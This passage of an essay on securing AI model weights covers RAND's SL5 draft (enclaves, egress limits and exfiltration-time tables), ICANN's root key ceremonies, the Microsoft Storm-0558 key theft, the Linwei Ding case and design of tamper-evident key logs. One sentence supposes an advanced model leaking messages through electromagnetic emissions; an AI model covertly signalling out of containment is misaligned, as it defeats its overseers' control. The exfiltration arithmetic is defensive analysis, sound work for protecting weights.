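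Even if a check finds no problems, it doesn't show whether the second person thinks before approving, or whether a thief could deceive or bribe her. The SL5 draft therefore includes another barrier that applies regardless of anyone's approval.

### Inside a weight enclave

Under the SL5 draft, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network it would build weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the machines that need the weights. Only training, fine-tuning, inference and research into how a model works internally would happen in the enclaves.

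Each enclave sits in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not network them directly to one another. The wider SL5 network can link different sites, and for those links the draft calls for two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

Only authorised software may run in an enclave, and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it goes in. Nobody may open an interactive coding session, which is how researchers usually run commands and see the results. The AI chips must support attestation, which means that each chip produces a signed statement of the software it started with. An outsider can check this statement rather than take an administrator's word for what is running.

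Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's hardware doesn't fully deliver this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on protections in a separate processor, and commercial chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. Current products also don't prevent an attacker from combining several authorised operations, each harmless alone, into a program that leaks data.

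The last layer is an egress limit. Hardware on the enclave's boundary restricts how many bits per second can leave, whatever they contain and whoever sends them. If a company has to move more data than the limit allows, people carry the data out on encrypted drives.

### Two terabytes at one megabit a second

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such limits by pointing out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than that, regardless of how he attacked. Similarly, a limit on the speed of outgoing data caps how much a thief can steal in any given period.

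A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could send the whole file out in about 44 hours, which fits within a weekend. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 185 days.

Those times assume that the thief copies the file uncompressed. The thief could compress it to four bits per weight, which would cut both its size and the copying time to a quarter. If several enclaves hold the same model, the thief could also take a different part from each. The last column below assumes five enclaves, each with its own limit.

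| Egress limit per enclave | Full 2 TB | Compressed to 0.5 TB | Compressed, from five enclaves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 5 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 5 years | 15 months | 3 months |

A limit that appears to provide half a year may therefore provide only nine days. A company with several enclaves has to set one combined limit for all of them.

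A longer theft also gives defenders more time to detect it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models this with a fixed chance of detection per day, so compression helps the thief finish before anyone notices. If that chance were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the thief would stay undetected for the full 185 days about 2% of the time, and for 46 days about 39% of the time.

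The limit must still allow legitimate use. One megabit per second can carry 125,000 characters of plain text each second, enough for about 5,000 people reading continuously. That could be enough for a research company's own staff, but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. It would also serve fewer AI agents than people, because agents read much faster. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less out, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or having it send a brief plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a similar scheme, in which the strongest model answers only narrow questions and a weaker one writes the full text. It also proposes compressing text before it leaves the enclave, since text generally compresses much better than weights.

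Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure for the limit, and they list the exact thresholds among their open questions. They want each company to choose a limit that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time, given the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The method depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave, and they say a company for which this isn't true needs other controls.

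An egress limit does not protect small secrets. At 1 megabit a second, a 10-megabyte file describing a new training method would leave in 80 seconds. A 256-bit decryption key would leave in less than a thousandth of a second, which is serious if the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup or from one of those drives. An enclave with a strict egress limit therefore also needs hardware that keeps the keys from leaving.

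### A test that assumes everyone is corrupt

A checker has to examine how people behave to test AC-3(2), but can test the egress limit while assuming that those people are all working for the thief.

A tester puts a machine inside the enclave and fills it with random data, which doesn't compress. She takes every administrator's password, has two custodians approve all her requests, and sends data out as fast as the machine allows for an hour. A meter outside the enclave counts the data that arrives. A limit of 1 megabit a second allows at most 450 megabytes in that time, so if the meter reads 460, the limit has failed, whatever the reason.

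The checker can set *q*, the chance that a colleague approves the thief's request, to 1, and the bound still holds. She doesn't need a complete key log or to judge the custodians' honesty. NIST's control on preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, already requires organisations to run tests of this kind, but the SL5 draft lets each company decide how often.

The measurement covers one line on one day. Someone could reprogram the device a week later, so a checker would want a limit that software inside the enclave can't change, a seal on the box, and the right to come back unannounced. She also has to establish that no second line leaves the building. This is the same completeness problem as with the twelve readers, but much easier, because cables out of one building are easier to count than the accounts, groups and service identities that might reach a file. The draft also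 helps by banning wireless devices from the protected areas. It requires shielded racks for the machines that hold weights, partly because an advanced model might be able to send messages through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

The encrypted drives are the weak point. When a transfer is too large for the egress limit, someone carries it out on a drive, and its security again depends on who approved it, who holds the key and whether the log is accurate. The limit removes the need to trust approvers for all but the largest transfers, and a copy of the weights is among the largest.

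### Passing on paper

A common complaint is that long lists of controls reward paperwork. A company can satisfy many of them by writing a policy, and a team that has to report progress will tend to finish the easy ones first. The share of controls met can also mislead, because it doesn't measure the share of attackers stopped. A company that meets 261 of SL3's 262 controls, or 99.6%, could still have its weights stolen if the missing control is the one that covers backups.

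In a separate report on compliance regimes, RAND looked at nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified four elements, including leadership, that a regime needs to achieve compliance and promote security. It makes sense to name both goals, because a company can comply without promoting security.

The SL5 draft is more open to the complaint than its strictness suggests. Its building rules come from the US intelligence agencies' standard for secret facilities, but it lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify the result. Thiergart and colleagues ask in their appendix whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It's hard to see how it could give much without an outside examiner, because a chief security officer who has spent years and a large budget on a building would be reluctant to fail it.

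One remedy is to test the system by attacking it. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked what the field should do next. They ranked better protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. They ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system as a real adversary would, second in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and two of his co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells both services, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. I don't treat the ranking as neutral, but the case for attacking the system hardly depends on it, because an attempt can show whether a storage console denies an administrator access, which a document can't.

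### The price in research speed

Most of the measures that would keep out a state attacker also hinder researchers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, listed isolation from outside networks, tighter supply chains and fewer employees with access. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that she warned such steps could slow model development.

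Thiergart and colleagues address part of this through the network's layout. Untested code can't enter an enclave, but researchers can still try things quickly on the wider SL5 network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined environments. The draft slows work that touches the weights so that other work can stay fairly fast. A company would have to try this to learn how much research can stay outside the enclaves.

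Thiergart and colleagues have no such answer for training across several sites. When machines train a model together, they regularly exchange gradients, the corrections that each round of training makes to the weights. There is one correction per weight, so for the 2-terabyte model, a full set at the same precision is another 2 terabytes. An egress limit that holds back the weights for 185 days would hold back the gradients just as long, because the hardware can't distinguish between them. Companies can compress the gradients to send them faster, but a thief could do the same with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. For some kinds of training, they suggest carrying drives between sites once a day, but they call the idea speculative and ask for better ones.

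RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses an easier problem by describing an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. The design uses data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only, and mathematical proofs for the most critical parts. RAND says that proven technology is enough to build such a facility today, whereas in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. But the software is fixed and connections are limited, and RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

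### Against a determined state

Even a system that fully meets SL5 is only expected to be one that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They also say the best available defences against poisoned training data and other malicious inputs are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, so they require companies to hold outside data in a separate area for screening and to invest in better detection.

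Today's companies are some way below that. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify the story. Rosen said on the record that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". It's unclear from the press accounts who made the assessments or whether they used RAND's 262 controls. If they did, the result is unsurprising, since a company that started the day RAND published the controls would finish between February and August 2027. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic told reporters it had invested significantly in securing its weights.

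Staff vetting is probably the hardest gap to close. A government can check applicants against intelligence files, while a company has only what it can lawfully find out and what applicants and their references tell it. Thiergart and colleagues give this as a reason for dual authorisation, which at least forces a foreign intelligence service to recruit two people. But an attacker with $1 billion and several years may not find it much harder to recruit a second person, and two custodians acting together could approve a drive full of weights and carry it out of the building. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether companies will need the government to do it for them.

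## The key ceremony of the internet's naming system

The SL5 draft calls for two people to approve an action on the weights, and both are likely to work for the same company. Since 2010, ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses, has used a larger group to guard a much smaller secret, a cryptographic key. The people whose cards unlock the key don't work for ICANN, and anyone can watch them unlock it.

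The secret is the private half of the cryptographic key at the top of the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of machines. The private half signs the shorter-lived keys that sign the top level of the DNS. This lets a computer with the public half confirm that nobody has altered an answer in transit.

The top key in the internet's naming system is called the root key signing key, or KSK. ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages it and publishes under the name IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The American company Verisign holds the shorter-lived keys that the KSK signs. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, PTI usually holds four ceremonies a year, and at each one it signs the keys that Verisign will need for three months. The ceremonies normally alternate between El Segundo in California and Culpeper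 in Virginia, where PTI keeps a complete replica of the facility.

### An afternoon in El Segundo

PTI held the 62nd ceremony on 12 August 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* lists check-in and lunch from 11.30 a.m., the ceremony from 1 p.m. until about 5 p.m., and the following day as a reserve.

The building has nested security zones called tiers. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, the ceremony administrator, a staff member who runs the event, may enter the first three tiers alone. To enter the ceremony room or the safe room behind it, she needs an internal witness. Some doors scan fingerprints and retinas, according to Vumetric's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020), a reposted blog item. The scanners keep out a stranger with a stolen badge, while the witness requirement guards against misuse by the administrator, who has her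 own badge.

Two other people, the safe security controllers, each open one of two safes. The first contains the hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that sign with the KSK but never release it. The second contains the smart cards that unlock the modules, each kept in a deposit box. A controller acting alone could therefore reach the modules or the cards, but not both. Each deposit box also needs two keys. The administrator has a guard key that fits every box, and the card's crypto officer has the other, so neither can take the card out alone.

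The modules and cards are in tamper-evident bags, which show damage if someone opens them. ICANN's script for the seventh ceremony lists the bags' maker and item number, so a thief could buy more of them and reseal the contents, but he would have much more trouble matching the old bag's serial number. The administrator therefore reads each serial number aloud, and the witness compares it with the record from the last time anyone sealed that item. For a module in El Segundo in August, that would normally be the February record. This check guards against people who can reach the safes between ceremonies, including the controllers. It works because the old number is already public and the thief can't change it, and digital logs need the same property.

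At least three of the site's seven crypto officers must then supply their cards. According to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*, the officers are volunteers from the internet community who also act as witnesses.

The staff connect the module to a computer with no network connection. They start the computer from a system image that IANA publishes with its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so viewers can check whether a technician has swapped the software. A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the company's signing request from her own copy. Without that step, three honest officers might unlock the module for a false request because they all trusted one screen, as the approvers did in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

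The signing is quick. The names of the published logs show four signing runs between 22:01 and 22:17 UTC, two hours after the ceremony began. The staff spent most of the afternoon unlocking things, checking them and locking them up again. PTI signed four alternative sets of keys because it was about to replace the KSK. Judging by the labels, one set was for going ahead with the replacement, one for postponing it and two for backing out.

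Afterwards the staff seal the modules and cards in new bags, record the new numbers and return everything to the safes. The participants sign the witness's copy of the script.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* describes the ceremony as a public event, with a live broadcast, a few places for observers and a draft script to read beforehand. IANA later publishes the annotated script, the footage from three audit cameras, the signing logs and the module's own log, so anyone can compare what the staff planned with what they did. The locks and bags protect ICANN from particular people, and the published records let outsiders check ICANN itself. Anthropic's two-party control has no equivalent to these public records.

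### Three of seven, and five of seven

Choosing *k* in a k-of-n rule means balancing the risk that a few corrupt people can misuse the key, if *k* is low, against the risk that a few absences can stop the work, if it is high. Suppose, for illustration, that each of seven card holders has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 20% chance of being unable to attend on a given day, and that all these chances are independent.

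| Cards needed, out of seven | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Chance that too few can attend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | Less than one in a billion | 79% |

Requiring three cards keeps both risks below 1%, which suits a job that comes round every quarter.

PTI has a stricter rule for its backup. If it lost every working module, it would have to restore the KSK from an encrypted copy. Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, each have a share of the secret that protects this copy. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the threshold at five of the seven shares, so a thief would have to corrupt five people. A 15% chance that too few holders are available on a given day is tolerable because the recovery can wait until more holders arrive.

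The usual method for sharing a key among several people, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids two problems with cutting the key into seven pieces. The loss of one piece would ruin the key, and a thief with four would have more than half of it. In Shamir's method with a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A person with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height.

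For a threshold of five, the line becomes a curve:

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴

Here *s* is the secret and the other four coefficients are random. Five points determine the curve, while four leave every value of *s* equally likely. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, which makes this exactly true.)

The three-card rule is weaker than the rule for recovery shares in one respect. Each module contains the whole KSK and checks that three cards are present, so a flaw in the module could let someone use the key with fewer than three. Better equipment wouldn't help a thief who had only four recovery shares, provided that whoever made the shares chose the random numbers properly.

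The table's weakest assumption is that the card holders are independent. A shared employer or government can put pressure on all seven, so ICANN picks card holders from different countries and employers. The script for the seventh ceremony has a space for each participant's citizenship.

This spread gives less protection against someone who controls the building. The crypto officers take home only the keys to their deposit boxes, so the cards stay in the same room as the modules, behind locks that someone could drill through. The recovery share holders keep their shares themselves.

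### Auditors and a public inventory

Film of a ceremony doesn't show what happened in the building during the preceding months. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* summarises an audit policy that requires staff to keep every visit to the facilities and every operation with the private key traceable. An outside firm audits compliance, and Stackscale lists the firm's representative among the people at the ceremony. The auditor depends partly on help from ICANN, whose security team assists the external auditors and also conducts the internal audits. This is common in auditing, but it is a good reason to have unpaid witnesses as well.

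The volunteers have improved the procedure. According to ICANN's *Revised DPS for the Root Zone KSK*, they suggested that staff test the cards a ceremony doesn't need. If each ceremony uses only three cards, others could stop working without anyone noticing until a regular officer is ill and one of them is needed.

IANA's list of ceremonies also helps an outsider begin to address the completeness problem, which is much harder for weights. PTI generates each KSK inside a module at a ceremony, and the list gives the dates when modules entered service and when staff destroyed them. Module 5W, for instance, entered service in August 2019. Staff destroyed it at the August 2026 ceremony, and IANA published a certificate of its destruction. A reader could trace each listed module this way. The list can't rule out a secret copy of a key, but making one would have required extracting the key from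 a module designed to prevent that.

### The safe that wouldn't open

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance in El Segundo found they couldn't open one of the safes. ICANN's *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) announced a postponement and named Culpeper as a possible alternative site. A commenter on the blog Schneier on Security, apparently with inside knowledge, wrote that the safe's lock was already due for replacement and that staff were opening the safe to do that work.

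Kim Davies, PTI's president, told the technical community in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) that he had briefed the volunteers and that repairs would begin on Friday 14 February. On Saturday he wrote that the ceremony would miss its new starting time of 18:00 UTC. Four hours after that starting time, he reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and workers were fitting a new lock. The ceremony took place on 16 February, at least 75 hours late.

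The DNS kept working. PTI had planned to sign keys for the quarter beginning on 1 April, so it had seven weeks to spare, and it had a second building to fall back on. Without these reserves, being locked out for about four days could have caused an outage, and people who expect outages tend to keep a backup means of access. The accident also tested how well the safe resisted being forced open. Workers who had permission and no fear of being caught needed more than a day to open it, though they presumably took more care of the contents than thieves would.

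Two months later, the pandemic stopped the volunteer card holders from travelling. Domain Incite (2020) reports that DNS validation would have started to fail in July without a ceremony. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how four volunteers sent in their deposit-box keys and staff acted as their surrogates. ICANN had also considered drilling out three deposit boxes, but the trouble with the safe in February deterred it, according to The Register (2020). Staff signed nine months of keys at once so that the next ceremony could be held later.

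For that one afternoon, ICANN's employees had the modules, the guard key and the officers' keys. The three-card rule still worked mechanically, but it no longer required anyone outside ICANN to be in the room. The volunteers had consented and the cameras were running, so this was much better than a secret exception. But a single virus had kept all seven holders at home. The table's figure for the chance of that, about one in 78,000, assumes that their absences are independent, and they weren't.

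### A new key in October 2026

Changing the KSK is slow because resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, need the public half in advance to check signatures. ICANN first changed it in October 2018, a year late because its measurements of who was ready were hard to interpret. The pandemic delayed the second change. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, recounts that PTI generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it because its HSMs were reaching the end of their support. The owner of a key locked inside a device needs to plan how to move it if the key is to outlast the device.

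PTI generated the current key, KSK-2024, in April 2024 and published its public half in January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically would trust it after observing it for 30 days. By July 2026, according to ICANN's blog, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had adopted it. That figure excludes resolvers that don't report. Two days before the switch to the new key, Huston (2026), in *Rolling the root key*, was still asking how many resolvers had adopted it.

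PTI switched to KSK-2024 on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned and was assessing reports of trouble on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key's revocation for 11 January 2027 and its removal from the DNS for 22 March.

ICANN could therefore make a stolen KSK useless by replacing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers both theft and loss of the key. An emergency replacement would be disruptive, but forgeries made with the old key would fail once resolvers stopped trusting it. A developer has no comparable way to make stolen model weights useless.

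### Where a ceremony would suit weights

The root key signing key (KSK) is 256 bytes long, and a 2-terabyte model is about eight billion times larger. A hardware security module (HSM) can do all the signing the KSK is needed for without releasing the key. No HSM can run a large language model, so an HSM can protect only the key that decrypts the weights. Once an inference server has decrypted the weights, they are in its memory, and the card holders have no further control over them.

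Using such a ceremony daily would also take far too many people. Ondřej Filip's slides record a ceremony in May 2022 that took 14 people six hours, or 84 person-hours. If a company restarted 100 inference servers a day and held such a ceremony for each restart, it would need over 1,000 full-time staff to attend them.

ICANN has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since machines have to sign DNS data far more often than four times a year. Its solution is to have the card holders use the KSK to approve Verisign's keys for a quarter, and Verisign's machines then sign the data with those keys. An AI developer could do the same, with a quorum meeting every three months to sign a list of the servers and software allowed to decrypt the weights. Those servers could then start without anyone's help, and attestation would let the key system confirm that a server was running software on the list.

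A similar ceremony for approving inference servers would give weaker protection than the original. A thief who stole one of Verisign's keys could forge answers only until the key's approval expired or ICANN intervened, but a thief who broke into an approved inference server for long enough to copy the weights would have them permanently. A quarterly ceremony would protect only the list of approved servers, so other controls, such as an egress limit, would have to protect the servers themselves.

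A full ceremony makes more sense for things a company does rarely and can't undo. It could hold one to create the master decryption key, restore a backup, send a model to a new cloud partner, or carry an encrypted drive out of an SL5 enclave. Numbered bags would suit those drives. Some card holders could come from outside the company, which would address a weakness of Anthropic's rule, where the second person is a colleague who may approve almost anything plausible. The company would need a second site or some spare time in case a safe jams.

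Broadcasting the event is harder to copy. ICANN can publish nearly everything because only the key is secret, and a developer could likewise publish its script, bag numbers and software hashes without exposing any weights. ICANN also publishes the names of the card holders, but if a developer expects to be targeted by a foreign intelligence service with $1 billion to spend, publishing the names would give that service a list of people to bribe or threaten. The developer could show the names only to an auditor, but then everyone else would have to take the auditor's word that the card holders don't all answer to the same boss.

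## Access logs at Microsoft and Google

ICANN publishes the logs of its signing ceremonies, so anyone can check them. Most companies keep their logs private and find out only after a theft whether they recorded what they need to know. Microsoft was in this position in 2023, after hackers used one of its signing keys to read the email of American officials. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

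### A key from 2016

When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail servers check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone with the key can therefore forge a token for any user the key covers.

The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the system for consumer accounts. Microsoft replaced the keys in that system by hand and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped replacing them altogether. It had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. Microsoft had no automatic warning about the age of its active keys, and in 2023 its mail servers still accepted tokens signed with the 2016 key.

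A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart, so some applications, including business email, accepted either kind. This flaw let the thieves use the old key to get into almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

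The hackers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and the Board links to China, read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

### The customer who read the log

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff saw odd access to its mail systems, and the next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes, to compare the applications opening mailboxes with the ones that normally did. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal too, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft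 on 16 June.

Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device. Ten days later it discovered that they were using tokens that its identity system had never issued, signed with its own 2016 key.

The State Department could read MailItemsAccessed only because it paid for a premium licence, which few if any other victims had. The Commerce Department didn't have one. Microsoft switched the log on for Commerce after the break-in, but couldn't supply earlier entries because it hadn't collected them. Microsoft first told Commerce that the hackers had taken data on 21 June. Logs it provided later showed the first access on 6 June.

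The US cybersecurity agency CISA re-enacted the email theft and concluded that the hackers couldn't have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any customer with the log could in principle have caught them, but the Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail because it is so large.

### Forty-six theories

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key, ranging from theft by an insider during the key's creation to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 the company published the explanation it thought most probable. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the crash dump, a snapshot of the system's memory, had contained the key. Staff had then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account.

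Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a dump containing the key. It told the Board in November but didn't correct its public statement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before Microsoft bought his employer, Affirmed Networks, in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave him credentials for its own network. The hackers captured one of his tokens and used it to log in as him, then looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspects this breach is connected to the stolen key but has no direct evidence.

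The Board found that Microsoft lacked the logs or other forensic data to establish how or when the thieves took the key. As a result, Microsoft couldn't be sure that it had closed the route they used, or that they hadn't taken other keys. An AI developer with no logs that found its model running on an outsider's servers would have to suspect every access point.

Microsoft could trace the thieves' activity after it revoked the 2016 key. Its own systems no longer signed anything with that key, so any new signature had to come from the thieves. Microsoft believes it identified every person they targeted. A developer could prepare the same check by keeping a retired decryption key in the key service, along with a decoy file that the key decrypts, and raising an alarm whenever the key is used.

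### What Microsoft has changed

By September 2024 Microsoft had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules (HSMs) and automated key replacement. In April 2025 it announced that the consumer signing service now ran on confidential virtual machines, which are meant to keep a program's memory private even from the computer's operator. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025), Charlie Bell, the company's head of security, said these steps helped against the methods "that we suspect the actor used". Microsoft still hadn't established which method it was.

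In November 2025 Microsoft reported that it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for its business identity system. It also reported that its policy was to keep security logs for two years, and that more than 72% of its services fully complied with a standard log format. Investigators would presumably find it harder to trace a stolen token through the services that did not fully comply.

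Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) is the fourth on its Secure Future Initiative, the programme it began after the theft. Three objectives have reached their target, three are close, and twelve have made significant progress. The accompanying post, *Securing our future* (2026), adds that the company has revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources. All these figures are Microsoft's own. The post concludes that such defences last only when a company validates them continuously, and that periodic audits aren't enough.

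### Linwei Ding's badge

Unlike the thieves in the Microsoft case, who were outsiders with a forged identity, Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer with legitimate access to the files he took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

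The files contained AI trade secrets, not model weights. They described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models.

While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge several times while he was in China promoting the company, so that he would seem to be working from his office. If so, the entry log showed Ding at the office when he was away, even though the equipment had correctly recorded his badge. Anyone checking his attendance would have needed to compare the log with a second record, such as camera footage or the location of his logins.

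In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't prove that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but the theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

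The uploads went on for about a year. In the August ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen.

Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury wasn't persuaded, but broad access does make a log harder to interpret. A thirteenth reader stands out when only twelve people may open a file, but one more reader doesn't when thousands open it in the normal course of work.

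### What a key log needs

A key log for model weights should first of all record every use. It is safest for the key service to write the log entry before it decrypts anything, and to refuse the request if it can't write the entry. A fault like the one that stopped Anthropic's filters and their records would then block access. But inference servers also can't start while the log is down. Microsoft stopped replacing its keys after an outage, and a company whose log caused an outage might be tempted to switch off this rule, so it should run a second log server from the beginning.

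Even this logging covers only requests that reach the key service. Storm-0558 signed its tokens with its own software, so even a complete log of Microsoft's signing service wouldn't have recorded them. A key log can be complete only if the key can't leave the device that keeps the log, which is a good reason to use a hardware security module (HSM).

Each entry should also identify a person, because someone else can use a genuine credential, as happened with Ding's badge and the engineer's token. The entry should record the account, the device, the physical security key and the approval number. For an inference server, it should record the software the server was running and who approved it. If an AI agent made the request, the entry should name both the agent and the employee it was working for. A thief can still fake some of these details, but faking all of them consistently is harder than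 using someone else's badge.

The people whose actions are logged shouldn't control where the log is stored. An administrator who can open the weights and edit the log can remove the evidence of their access. Entries should therefore go straight to a system that another team runs, where administrators with access to the weights can add entries but can't change or delete them.

Verifying access controls is harder when a cloud company owns the machines. The Board recommended that cloud providers give customers a record of all access to their data, including the provider's own, at no extra charge. Such a record would give Anthropic some evidence about the technicians at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about. It would be weaker evidence than Anthropic's own logs, because the provider would be recording its own conduct.

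The Board recommended keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires, with ten years or more for some valuable records. For a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and revoked in 2023, that would mean keeping all logs since 2016 until at least 2025. Microsoft dated the break-in using logs with a standard retention period of thirty days, and the Board heard that the hackers may have started before the period those logs covered. If they stole the key in 2021, a thirty-day log of the theft would have been deleted about two years before anyone looked for it.

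Key logs take up so little space that storage is not a good reason to keep them only briefly. A key service that wrote 100,000 entries a day, at 500 bytes each, would produce about 18 gigabytes a year. Ten years of these logs would take up less than a tenth of the space of a 2-terabyte model.

Somebody also has to read the logs. The State Department had the entries and a team that had spent three years learning what normal access looked like. The Board wants key logs analyzed continuously. A checker can test whether this happens by having someone open a decoy file at 3 a.m. without approval and timing how long it takes for anyone to question the access.

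### Chains and trees of hashes

Separate storage protects a log from the engineers it covers, but someone still administers the storage. Hashes let an outsider detect changes by that person too. In a hash chain, each entry carries a hash of the one before:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ)

Here H is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the fingerprint after entry *n*. If an administrator alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

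She can recompute all 501 fingerprints in an instant, though, so the chain protects nothing unless somebody else has a copy of a later one. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, the only entries she can rewrite undetected are those added since the last delivery. Some HSMs do part of this themselves. A report on the mailing list of Arch Linux, a free operating system, describes a module that logs every operation it performs and lets users check the log for tampering.

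Checking one entry in a chain is slow because the auditor needs every entry between it and the fingerprint she trusts. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes this much faster. For a log with eight entries, the company hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes. It repeats the pairing to get two hashes, then one, called the root. The auditor keeps only the root.

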